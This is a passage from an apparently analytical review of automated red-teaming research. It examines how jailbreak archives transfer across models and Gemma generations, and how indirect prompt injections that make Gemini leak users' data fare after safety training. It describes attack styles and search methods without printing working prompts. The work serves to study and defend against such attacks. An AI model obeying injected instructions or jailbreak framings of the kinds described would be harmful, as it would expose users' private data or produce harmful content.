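REINFORCE, which trains a prompt-writing model with no reward for variety, fills the fewest cells but has the strongest prompts on average. QDRT's lead over it comes entirely from filling more cells. If every prompt lost half its fitness on a new model, QDRT would score 47, GFlowNets 39 and REINFORCE 32. QDRT would still score highest, although its prompts transferred no better than the other methods' prompts. Coverage on the new models is even less informative, because a filled cell may hold an attack that failed.

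This may not matter to a tester who only wants to find as many kinds of failure as possible, because the set that starts with more filled cells and ends with a higher total is the better one to replay. But the result doesn't show that diversity makes a prompt more likely to work on other models. Testing that would require sets of equal size, drawn from the same cells and matched for fitness on Gemma-2-9B. Even then, QDRT would differ from its rivals in more than diversity, since it trains several prompt writers and assigns different attack styles to each, so the fairest comparison would vary only the diversity of the prompts.

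### Which kinds of attack recur across models?

An average transfer rate can hide the difference between attack styles that work on many models and those that work on only one. Mitra looked for this difference in the archives from four separate searches, against GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral-small-2, a small open coding model without dedicated safety training. One text encoding was among the top attacks for three of the four models. Mitra suggests that attacks that disguise the text generalise, while those that rely on a persona or a claim of authority are more model-specific.

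Mitra warns that these are observations on the archives' best examples, not a controlled transfer experiment, and no prompt from one model's archive was tried on another model. The comparison is also weaker than "three of four models" sounds. Every strategy worked on Devstral, so its top attacks reveal little about its particular weaknesses, and no attack on Claude got more than an ambiguous response. Only GPT-4o mini and Gemini remain, and two models would share a top encoding among six by chance at least one time in six.

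The judge may also have scored encoded prompts too highly. It checked for stock refusal phrases, so a model that misread the encoding and gave a harmless reply could be scored as compliant. Mitra checked 50 responses by hand and found no refusals scored as compliance, but this doesn't rule out harmless answers that were not refusals. Most of the apparent success of the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues examined came from such answers.

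A transfer matrix for each attack style would test the idea directly. Rainbow Teaming's grid already labels prompts by attack style, so researchers could replay its archives one style at a time without running new searches.

### Why is transfer asymmetric?

Exchanging the source and the target changes both the prompts and the model that receives them. Suppose that, on a suitable scale, each entry of the matrix is the sum of three parts:

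T[i,j] = a_i + w_j + s_ij.

Here a_i is the strength of the archive from model i, w_j is the weakness of target j, and s_ij is the effect of any training that the two models share. If shared training helps equally in both directions, the difference between them is

T[i,j] − T[j,i] = (a_i − a_j) + (w_j − w_i).

Weaknesses that two models share can explain why both fail on the same prompts. They affect transfer equally in both directions, so the asymmetry has to come from stronger archives, weaker targets or both.

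Weak targets clearly contribute to transfer, since the same prompts evolved against Llama 3 succeed more than twice as often on Mistral as on Llama 2. But Samvelyan and colleagues' matrix also contains evidence against the idea that weak models fail on almost anything, whatever the wording. Prompts evolved against Llama 2 succeed 95% of the time on Llama 2 and 64% of the time on Mistral, so at least 31% of them work on the harder model and fail on the easier one. The matrix has no plain prompts, so it can't directly test how much the evolved wording matters.

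Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found something similar. They sent each model the final request from the attacks found against it, without the preceding conversation. These requests succeeded 48% of the time on gpt-oss 120B, the highest rate of the four models tested. But when attacks found against the other three models were replayed on gpt-oss 120B, they succeeded only 11% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the four. The comparison is rough because the requests may have differed between models, but how readily a model answers bare requests evidently doesn't determine how it responds to attacks found against other models.

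The other possibility is that searching against a harder model selects stronger attacks. If the first bookshop's chatbot names the culprit whenever anyone asks, a search against it won't favor disguised prompts. The search's judge can still score the more revealing of two answers higher, but this rewards prompts for asking about the right detail rather than for overcoming a refusal. If the chatbot next door refuses unless the request is very well disguised, a search against it keeps only prompts that overcome refusals, and those should also work on the first chatbot.

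The row averages fit this account, but the columns fit less well. On Mistral, the archives from Llama 2 do worst, and those from Vicuna, a much weaker source, do best. On Qwen3 8B, attacks from gpt-oss 120B reach 70%, those from gpt-oss 20B reach 82% and those from Llama 3.1 70B reach 92%, which is the reverse of the order this account predicts. Harder sources have an advantage mainly on hard targets, where the best attacks come from another model by the same developer. Llama 3's archives reach 36% on Llama 2, where nothing else exceeds 3%. Attacks from gpt-oss 120B reach 72% on gpt-oss 20B, where nothing else exceeds 16%.

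In both matrices, the two hardest models are also relatives, so neither matrix can separate the strength of an attack from the family it came from. GPT-4o is the cleanest comparison because it is a fairly hard target and its developer made none of the sources. Llama 3's archives do best on it and Mistral's do worst, as the account predicts. But Llama 2's archives are only 7 points ahead of Vicuna's, with a standard deviation of 8. Vicuna's archives do more than three times as well as Mistral's, although the two sources were equally easy to attack, so something other than the difficulty of the source must matter.

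Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues recommend large open models as sources for attacks that should transfer widely. Their test on closed models used only attacks from gpt-oss 120B, so it doesn't show whether attacks from an easier source would have done worse.

### What do related models share?

Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee good transfer. Vicuna and Llama 2-chat both build on Llama 2's base model, yet only 3% of the prompts in archives evolved against Vicuna succeed on Llama 2-chat. Archives evolved against Llama 2-chat do about as well on the unrelated Mistral as on Vicuna. If model family affects transfer in these matrices, it may do so through shared safety training, which Llama 2-chat and Vicuna don't have.

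Angell and colleagues measured relatedness directly by comparing how models represent harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 such prompts, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly, then calculated how much two models' lists overlapped. They compared 20 open models this way and tested each on 10,329 attack prompts from a fixed set. A prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another, and the prediction was better for more similar pairs. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

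This suggests that shared representations play a role, but it can't explain the asymmetry, because Angell and colleagues averaged the two transfer directions for each pair of models. Separate results for each direction would show whether strong prompts from the harder model transfer better even when similarity is the same.

They also made models more similar by training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from another family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safeguards, they mixed in 5,120 of its own refusals. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42. Prompts that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, in all three pairs they tried and at every strength threshold. New attacks optimised against the student also transferred better after the training.

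The result is stronger evidence than a correlation, but training on refusals might also have made the student harder to attack. Fewer prompts would then have counted as strong, and those prompts would have been more effective attacks. Repeating the training with answers from an unrelated third model would test this explanation. If transfer to the original teacher rose just as much, similarity to the teacher would not be the cause.

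### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing matrices compare models that differ in base model, safety training and difficulty all at once. A better experiment would train models that vary these factors separately. Researchers could train each of two base models on two different safety datasets, lightly in one version and heavily in another, to produce eight models with hard and easy ones in each family. They would run three searches against each model, using a prompt writer and a final judge from outside both families, and replay every archive on all eight models and at least one unrelated model. They would also run plain prompts on every target as a baseline.

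| Explanation | What the replays should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Weak targets fail on almost anything | On lightly trained models, plain prompts do nearly as well as the archives |
| Harder sources select stronger attacks | Archives from heavily trained models do better on every target, including the unrelated one |
| A shared base model matters | At equal difficulty, archives do better on models with the same base |
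| Shared safety training matters | At equal difficulty, archives do better on models trained with the same safety data |

More than one row could be true, and the design would estimate the size of each effect. The replays would not explain why hard sources produce better attacks, if they do. To find out, the researchers could search the lightly trained models again with a stricter rule that keeps a prompt only if it succeeds in, say, nine of ten responses. If these archives then transferred as well as those from heavily trained models, the advantage of hard sources would come from the pressure they put on prompts, and an easy source with a strict rule would work as well.

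In the Gemma study, Mitra needed about four hours for each search and eight minutes for each replay. At those speeds, 24 searches and the replays among the eight models would take only about 120 hours of computing, in addition to the safety training.

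## Do old archives find failures in later versions of a model?

Old archives find some failures in later versions, but two studies with quality-diversity archives differ widely on how many. In Mitra's study, designed to compare versions of Google's Gemma models, only 1.4% to 7.9% of an archive's prompts drew a harmful response from another generation. On the two newest models, the old archives did no better than plain requests. Mitra published a revision of the study in November 2026 that changed its main result. In the Rainbow Teaming matrix, 57% of the prompts evolved against Llama 2 succeeded on its successor, Llama 3.

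### How Mitra tested four generations of Gemma

Mitra tested four Gemma models: Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters, 2024), Gemma 2 (9 billion, 2024), Gemma 3 (12 billion, 2025) and Gemma 4 (31 billion, 2026). Each attack combines a harmful request with one of six strategies, such as role play or hypothetical framing, and one of six text encodings (one of the encodings leaves the text unchanged). The requests come from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests in seven categories.

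The grid has 6 × 6 × 8 = 288 cells, one for each combination of strategy, encoding and category. Since HarmBench has only seven categories, at most 252 cells can hold an attack. Each search ran for 200 rounds of 50 candidates, for a total of 10,000, or about 40 per usable cell. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was a refusal, whether it was harmful and whether it was relevant to the request. An attack's fitness ranged from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a response that was both harmful and relevant.

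The searches used three random seeds per model and produced 12 archives. Mitra replayed each archive on the three models it had not been evolved against, for a total of 36 replays, and used the same judge throughout. Half of the replays run forward, from an older source model to a newer target, and half run backward.

### What the revision changed

The first version of the paper, *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, counted every non-refusal as a successful attack. The second version counts a response only if it contains harmful content. The table gives both success rates as percentages, averaged over the three seeds.

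| Test | Not refused | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh search on Gemma 1 | 59.4 | 21.3 |
| Fresh search on Gemma 2 | 45.5 | 19.0 |
| Fresh search on Gemma 3 | 68.7 | 33.7 |
| Fresh search on Gemma 4 | 33.9 | 12.3 |
| Other generations' archives on Gemma 1 | 49–52 | at most 7.9 |
| Other generations' archives on Gemma 3 | 44–46 | at most 7.9 |
| Other generations' archives on Gemma 4 | 14–18 | 1.4–2.8 |

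The stricter criterion cut the rates for fresh searches by a factor of 2 to 3 and those for replays by a factor of 6 to 16. Of every 100 old or new prompts that Mitra replayed on Gemma 3, about 45 got an answer, but at most 8 got a harmful one. Many of the harmless answers may come from models that misread the prompt, since five of the six encodings disguise the text.

The two criteria affect searches and replays differently because a search can replace a prompt that gets a harmless answer from the source model with one that gets a harmful answer. A replay can't replace its prompts, even though a prompt that drew a harmful answer from Gemma 2 may draw a harmless one from Gemma 3. The non-refusal rate counts both answers as successes.

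The revision matters most for the conclusion about Gemma 4. The first version compared the 44–46% of prompts that transferred to Gemma 3 with the 14–18% that transferred to Gemma 4, and concluded that Gemma 4's safety gains generalise beyond the attacks evolved against earlier models. Those figures show that Gemma 4 refuses more of the replayed prompts. But under the harm criterion, the prompts hardly work on any generation, so their failure on Gemma 4 is weak evidence of broader safety gains. Even if the archive were completely filled with 252 prompts, the rates under this criterion would amount to only about four to seven successes on Gemma 4. Transfer to Gemma 4 is still the lowest in the second version, but only by a few prompts.

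In the backward replays, about half of the newer models' prompts got past Gemma 1's refusals. The first version took this as evidence that the newer searches had discovered long-standing weaknesses, but harmful transfer was 7.9% or less in every direction, so that reading also has little support.

In the first version, archives from Gemma 1, 2 and 4 reached almost the same non-refusal rate on Gemma 3 (45.5%, 44.5% and 45.5%), largely in the same cells. For any two of these archives, the cells that succeeded in both made up 66% to 75% of the cells that succeeded in either. Gemma 3 therefore answered certain combinations of strategy, encoding and harm type almost regardless of which model the archive came from, which may explain what did carry over.

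### Old archives against plain prompts

Mitra's plain-prompt baseline is HarmBench's 400 requests without any strategy or encoding. The next table compares the percentage of harmful responses for this baseline, the replays and the fresh searches.

| Target model | Plain prompts | Archives from other generations | Fresh search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 5.2 | at most 7.9 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 5.2 | at most 7.9 | 19.0 |
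| Gemma 3 | 11.3 | at most 7.9 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 4.6 | 1.4–2.8 | 12.3 |

On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, no archive from another generation did better than the plain prompts. A developer who replayed the Gemma 3 archives on Gemma 4 would have found fewer failures per prompt than by sending the benchmark's requests unchanged. On Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, the best replays may have done slightly better than the plain prompts.

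This comparison puts reported figures side by side, and the prompts differ in more than their evolved wording. An archive has to fill its cells for all six encodings, so up to five sixths of its prompts may be disguised, while none of the plain prompts are. The proportions of harm types also differ, because the grid gives each category the same number of cells while the plain set follows HarmBench's mix. Mitra ran the plain baseline only once per model, and with 400 prompts, a measured rate of 4.6% could reflect a true rate of roughly 3% to 7%. The figures therefore support the claim that old archives did no better than plain prompts, but not that they did worse.

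A fairer test would use the same requests in both conditions. The tester would compare the model's response to each stored prompt with its response to the request it was built from, without the strategy or encoding. The unencoded cells of the archive would be the most informative, because a failure there can't come from the model misunderstanding a cipher.

The fresh searches look much better than the plain or replayed prompts, but each cell in a fresh search holds the best of about 40 candidates, while a plain or replayed prompt gets one try. Mitra's fresh rate measures how many kinds of attack the search can make work, and the plain rate measures how often a single request works. Picking 10,000 combinations at random and keeping the best for each cell would show how much of the gap comes from evolution rather than from the number of tries.

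Judge errors also account for some of the gap. The larger judge, Llama 3.1 70B, confirmed 34 of the 46 harmful labels it checked. If the same share held for all the archives, the fresh rates would fall to about 25% on Gemma 3 and 9% on Gemma 4, still several times the replay rates.

By these figures, the old archives are stale for Gemma 3, where a fresh search finds harmful responses in a third of the filled cells and replays find few. The gap is smaller for Gemma 4 because the fresh search also finds fewer harmful responses there.

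### How the weaknesses moved

Gemma's safety did not improve steadily. In the second version, fresh searches succeeded more often on Gemma 3 than on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 with every seed. The breakdown by harm type shows where the models changed. The full figures below, however, come from the first version and give the percentage of archive prompts each model did not refuse.

| Harm type | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
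|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cybercrime | 97 | 72 | 100 | 48 |
| Misinformation | 33 | 29 | 99 | 77 |
| General harm | 72 | 26 | 35 | 0 |
| Illegal activities | 44 | 33 | 50 | 0 |
| Chemical and biological | 41 | 32 | 55 | 0 |
| Harassment | 33 | 22 | 29 | 2 |

Gemma 4 refuses nearly everything in four of the seven categories and answers often in the other three. Misinformation changed most abruptly, rising from 29% on Gemma 2 to 99% on Gemma 3 and falling only partway back on Gemma 4.

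Under the harm criterion, cybercrime is the main weakness of the first three generations, but this weakness almost disappears in Gemma 4. Gemma 4 still answered about half of the cybercrime prompts, so most of those answers must have been harmless. Misinformation remains a problem, with harmful responses in 52.8% of Gemma 4's misinformation cells. If the seven categories fill equal shares of the archive, misinformation accounts for about three fifths of the harmful responses that the fresh searches drew from Gemma 4.

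A replay would have understated this weakness badly. At most 2.8% of an old archive's prompts succeed on Gemma 4. Suppose that every one of those successes were in misinformation, which makes up a seventh of the archive. The success rate in that category would then be

2.8% ÷ (1/7) ≈ 20%,

compared with 52.8% in the fresh searches. The real figure is probably lower, because some of the successes will have been in other categories. A developer with only the replay would see a model that fails on about one prompt in fifty, and might not notice that half of the misinformation cells can be made to fail.

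Replays can also fail to reveal a weakness that persists across versions. Fresh searches found cybercrime to be the main problem in Gemma 1, 2 and 3, yet at most 7.9% of the prompts in any of these models' archives succeeded on another generation. Some of those successes may well have been in cybercrime, but the low overall rate doesn't show that the whole category remained vulnerable.

The result also depends on which archive the developer kept. The three searches against Gemma 4 produced archives in which the model answered 2.8%, 50.0% and 91.7% of the cybercrime prompts, and one search stored no prompts for general harm. Gemma ran at temperature 0, so the differences come from the path each search took. Someone who saved only the 2.8% archive would have a poor set of cybercrime prompts to try on Gemma 5.

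HarmBench's unmodified requests, however, did reveal the setback in Gemma 3, where their success rate rose from 5.2% to 11.3% before falling to 4.6% in the next version. These requests are a static benchmark, so the result contradicts the first version's claim that static benchmarks would miss the rise and fall entirely. They do understate the problem, since a fresh search against Gemma 3 reaches three times their rate.

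### Three seeds, one family and growing models

The first version of the paper called the change from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 statistically significant (p = 0.030). The second version withdraws this and calls the result directional, because three seeds can't establish significance. If the two models were equally vulnerable, Gemma 3 would still score higher with all three seeds one time in eight. Oddly, the original test also rated the 23-point rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 as significant but not the 35-point fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, although the three searches against Gemma 4 agreed much more closely than those against Gemma 2.

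Under the harm criterion, the searches against Gemma 2 vary most, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points around a mean of 19.0%. The standard deviation is 1.3 points for Gemma 3 and 4.2 for Gemma 4. The low replay rates are better supported than the ranking of the models because they hold for all twelve pairs of generations.

Each generation is also larger than the one before, so the effects of size and safety training can't be separated. Size could make old prompts work better or worse. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-evaluated 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, found that large models can be more susceptible because they carry out sophisticated prompts better. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma may decode a disguised request that the earlier 7-billion-parameter model could not. That would make old prompts work better on new models, but they worked worst on the largest one.

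Mitra suggests that the change in Gemma 3 came from its new ability to process images, which required changes to the architecture that might have disrupted the safety training for text. Gemma 4 also processes images and has the lowest rates of the four, so image processing can't be the whole cause. Mitra lists other possibilities that the data can't exclude, including a different mix of training data, a different method of safety training, and greater capability, which gives a search more to exploit. Comparing models of the same size with and without image training would help test the image explanation.

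Judge models also disagree about which responses are harmful. In the first version's audit of 52 stored responses, Llama 3.1 8B and the 70B model agreed on 96% of refusals but only weakly on harm (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). For copyright, the small judge labelled every response harmful, while the large one labelled only half harmful. The revision therefore switched from measuring refusals, which the judges label consistently, to measuring harm, which is closer to what matters but harder to judge. At replay rates of 2%, even a few wrong labels could double or halve the result. People could settle this with little work by checking every response labelled harmful in the replays, because there are so few.

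### Later versions in other model families

The Rainbow Teaming matrix gives a very different result for its one comparable pair, Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, which are successive versions of nearly the same size. Archives built on Llama 2 had a 57% attack success rate on Llama 3, which is 60% of their rate on Llama 2. Archives built on Llama 3 had a 36% success rate on Llama 2.

Best-of-four scoring explains part of the difference. If all the prompts were equally reliable, 57% would correspond to about 19% per attempt, still more than twice the best rate between Gemma generations. The way the two searches produce prompts may matter more. Rainbow Teaming uses a language model to rewrite each prompt in fluent text, whereas Mitra's search combines fixed ingredients, and most of its cells require disguised text. The two studies also use different judges. Replaying Rainbow Teaming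 archives on the four Gemma models, with plain prompts as a baseline, would show whether the method or the model family is responsible.

Evidence from attacks collected without a quality-diversity grid is also mixed. 0DIN's *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, a company blog post from June 2026, reports results from running a known catalogue of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) on successive Anthropic models. The number that worked fell from 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8, and to 11 on Claude Fable 5, where the testers lost access before they had finished. The comparison between the two Opus versions is more useful. After that minor update, the catalogue still produced 70% as many working attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, likewise observed that attacks found on earlier versions of xAI's Grok often worked on later ones with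 minimal adaptation, but they didn't measure the success rate.

Minor updates may change a model less than a new generation does. The Gemma models differ in size and, from Gemma 3 onward, in architecture, so a prompt fitted to one is more likely to fail on the next. This would be easy to test on a series of closely spaced releases, and developers would learn how soon an archive becomes outdated.

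Whether newer models are harder to attack is a separate question. *JailMeter* found that attack success rates fell for newer models, most clearly within a family. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) found less steady progress. Under one automated attack method, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rejected 14% of attacks in its June 2023 version, 56% in the November version and 25% in the January 2024 version. Its rejection rate for plain harmful requests went from 71% to 100% and then 97.5% over the same versions, so plain requests barely showed the loss of protection, unlike in the Gemma study. These attack methods refine their prompts using the target's own responses, so the figures measure how vulnerable each version was, not whether a stored prompt still worked after an update.

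Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the clearest measurement of both. It studies attacks that hide instructions in material a model retrieves for its user, such as an email. An attack succeeds if the model sends the user's private information to the attacker. Across 1,799 prompts containing instructions optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

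They then ran three attack methods from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The table shows the success rate (%) of the best hidden instruction each method found.

| Attack method and setting | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, email | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Tree search, calendar | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor–critic, email | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Actor–critic, calendar | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam search, email | 74.8 | 4.2 |
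| Beam search, calendar | 98.6 | 0 |

The average for the fresh attacks fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 points, compared with 74 points in the replay. The researchers write that without the fresh attacks they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. The two tests aren't perfectly matched, because the fresh figures describe the best instruction from each method, while the replay covers a large set of prompts and more tools. Still, an attacker needs only one instruction that works, and in the calendar setting the tree search found one that worked almost as well as its best instruction had on the old model.

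The choice of attack method matters as much as the decision to search again. Beam search, which builds attacks from random-looking text, found almost nothing on Gemini 2.5, so a team that relied on it alone would have been more misled than a team that replayed the old attacks.

Stored attacks sometimes beat new ones. In an earlier experiment, the researchers added eight defences to Gemini 2.0 and compared stored instructions, optimised against the undefended model, with new ones optimised against each defence. The stored instructions did better in 8 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence. The researchers suspect that some defences make it harder to tell which changes improve an attack, without removing the underlying weakness. The stored instructions avoid that problem because they were optimised without the defence.

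One known difference between Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 4 is that Google had fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks produced with the same three methods. Some of the fall from 92% to 18% therefore reflects training on prompts similar to the replayed ones. The replay used tools that did not appear in that training, so the model could not simply have memorised the test cases, but it had been trained on the same style of attack.

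## What does an archive show after a model has been trained on it?

Replaying an archive against a model trained on it shows whether the model has learned to refuse those kinds of attack, but much less about whether it refuses other kinds. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, training cut the success rate of attacks in archives the model had never seen from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the trained model still reached a 39% success rate.

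### Rainbow Teaming's second search

Samvelyan and colleagues ran 15 searches against Llama 2-chat 7B, fine-tuned it to refuse the prompts in 12 of the resulting archives (1,200 prompts), and kept the other three (300 prompts) for testing.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out archives, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Held-out archives, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
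| PAIR on 100 harmful requests | 14% | 0% |
| Fresh Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |

A 0.3% success rate on 300 prompts means one attack succeeded. The fresh search, again run for 2,000 iterations, ended with working attacks in about 39 of its 100 cells. Training on similar archives had therefore made the old archives stale. A developer who ran only the held-out test would have thought the problem was almost solved.

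A model that refused every request would also score 0% on the held-out archives. The 39% shows that the tuned model does not refuse everything, and its maths and knowledge scores barely changed. Its helpfulness score from a reward model, which rates the quality of responses, fell from 0.518 to 0.513. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute this drop to training only on adversarial prompts. None of these tests measures how often the tuned model refuses harmless requests that resemble an attack.

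Meta tried to limit such refusals in its own training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) confirms that Rainbow Teaming was one source of adversarial examples for Llama 3's safety fine-tuning. Meta balanced adversarial prompts with "borderline" ones, which teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless lookalikes. Smaller models needed a higher proportion of safety data than larger ones. Because Meta combined several sources, the effect of the Rainbow Teaming prompts can't be isolated. If the Llama 3 model in the transfer matrix was trained on such prompts, that training didn't stop a fresh search from reaching 90% on it.

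### Three tests, from easiest to hardest

The easiest test is to replay the training prompts, which mainly checks whether the training worked. This test is still worth running after later updates, because further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

Replaying held-out archives is harder because the wording is new, but in the Rainbow Teaming experiment little else differed from the training data. All 15 searches attacked the same model and filled the same grid, and the same Llama 2 70B model wrote the prompts from the same examples of each attack style. For each held-out prompt, the training data therefore contained twelve prompts with the same harm type and attack style, one from each training archive. The model could pass by recognising the hundred combinations of harm type and attack style, without memorising any prompt.

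*AutoRed* (2025) reports a similar effect with a different prompt generator. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of the generator's prompts, the model did much better on a harder set from the same generator. They attribute the improvement to the similar style of the training and test prompts. Public test suites have the same weakness once developers train on them or on close imitations.

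A fresh search is the hardest of the three tests because it can adapt to what the model has learned. If the model now refuses one type of prompt, the search keeps whichever other prompts work.

PAIR uses no grid, yet its success rate also fell after the training, from 14% to zero. This is the best evidence that the model learned more than how to recognise a hundred types of attack. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that training on the archives also improves safety against attacks unlike the training data.

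That conclusion is plausible, but PAIR was already a weak attack, having succeeded on only about a quarter as many requests as Rainbow Teaming. Zero successes in 100 is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. In that earlier comparison, the version of PAIR that Llama Guard scored used the same prompt-writing model as Rainbow Teaming, so its prompts may have resembled the training data in style. A stronger attack that used a different model to write the prompts would have tested the claim better.

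### Why a fresh search still succeeds

Let q be the distribution of prompts that the old search tends to find, and let C be the types of prompt that the model has learned to refuse. Write q(C) for the share of the old search's prompts that belong to those types. If training stops exactly those prompts from working, then for a held-out archive

success after training ≈ success before training × (1 − q(C)).

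A fall from 92% to 0.3% implies that q(C) is about 99.7%, so training covered almost everything the old search was likely to find. But the formula gives no information about prompts the old search rarely found, and a new search can look for those.

Suppose the bookshop's chatbot gives away endings in response to both role-play prompts and clumsy questions about the last chapter. Role play works better, so the first search fills its archives with role play and discards the clumsy questions. The shop trains the chatbot on those archives, and every held-out role-play prompt then fails. In the next search, role play no longer beats the clumsy questions, so one of them becomes the elite. That question could have worked before training too, but no old archive contains it because each cell kept only its best prompt.

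As in the Gemma study, the fresh search also gets many tries per cell. If every new candidate had the same 0.3% chance as a held-out prompt, about 165 independent candidates per cell would be enough to reach 39%:

1 − (1 − 0.003)^165 ≈ 0.39.

With 2,000 iterations and 100 cells, each cell gets about 20 iterations. Repeated tries alone would produce only about 6% at one candidate per iteration, but could account for nearly the whole result at eight. To measure their effect, the tester could generate the same number of candidates in the style of the old archives, without feedback from the tuned model, and keep the best for each cell.

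*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports results that partly test the idea that attacks succeed where training data is missing. Google's training data for Gemini 2.5 included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar. Tree search's success rate nearly halved for email but barely fell for the calendar, which fits the idea well. However, the success rates of the other two attack methods fell more for the calendar, and the average fall across all three methods was about 47 points for both tools. The training evidently carried over to the calendar, although tree search, the strongest attack, still worked there.

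### More successful attacks, weaker defence

If training only protects against the types of attack in the training data, a large collection that repeats a few types should protect less than its size suggests. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with indirect prompt injections, the hidden instructions that Google also studied. It compared two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes injections, and neither keeps a quality-diversity archive.

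The tools PISmith and RL-Hammer each attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. He et al. then trained a copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen. One attack was a fixed set of injections, and the other two were new searches with up to about 250 attempts per task, one of which evolves a MAP-Elites grid. All three attacks used the same 40 tasks, and the worst-case rate is the highest of the three success rates.

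They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the actions it took when no injection was present. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. The table gives worst-case rates in per cent, including for He and colleagues' own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer data | PISmith data | PIPETTE-Red data |
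|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

PISmith's data gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. But Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If the two copies were equally vulnerable, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten. The other gaps are one or two tasks each, and in one of them PISmith's data gave the stronger defence. The Llama set-ups also hardly test the effect of collection size, because the two collections were almost equal there (1,783 and 1,671 injections). The results therefore show that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence,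 but not that it generally makes the defence worse.

PIPETTE-Red's results support this narrower reading. It produced the largest collection on both models (8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B) and the strongest defence in all four set-ups.

### The same trick in new wording

He et al. suspect that RL-Hammer and PISmith find one strategy that works and then repeat it across tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these act on an injection's text and don't check whether its strategy is new. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy its diversity reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training a model on thousands of variants of the same strategy may fix only one weakness.

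To test this, He and colleagues measured how many strategies each collection contained:

1. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details of the task.
2. An algorithm condenses these descriptions into a small dictionary of recurring strategies.
3. Another language model rates how fully the dictionary explains an attack from outside the collection, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

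If a tool kept discovering useful strategies, its dictionary should explain unseen attacks better as the collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama 3.1 8B. PISmith's stagnated or drifted downward after the first fifth or so of the run. PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60 and 0.77. It earns an extra reward for each injection, equal to

success × (1 − score),

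where success is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it doesn't. A working injection that the dictionary already explains earns almost nothing extra, however original its wording.

The evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The unseen attacks used for scoring came from the same fixed set that served as one of the three final tests, so the score may not generalize well to other attacks. Nobody has checked the rating model against human judgement, and the three collections differ in size and sampling as well as in strategy. He and colleagues don't call poor coverage the sole cause. A cleaner experiment would draw equally large training sets from one collection, some with many strategies and some with few.

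A quality-diversity archive should suffer less from this problem because each cell covers a different combination of harm type and attack style. But prompts in different cells may still use the same strategy. Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter and its main diversity measure, self-BLEU, both compare wording, which RL-Hammer learned to vary without changing its strategy. Twelve archives with 1,200 differently worded prompts may therefore contain far fewer than 1,200 distinct strategies.

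Results from He and colleagues also show why a low attack rate after training can be misleading. Supervised fine-tuning produced lower worst-case rates than reinforcement learning in every pairing, but on Llama 3.1 8B it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 40% to about 16% with either tool's data. An agent that gives up on most tasks has fewer chances to obey an injection. The equivalent check for chatbots is to send harmless requests alongside the archive.

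### How large is the gap on other trained models?

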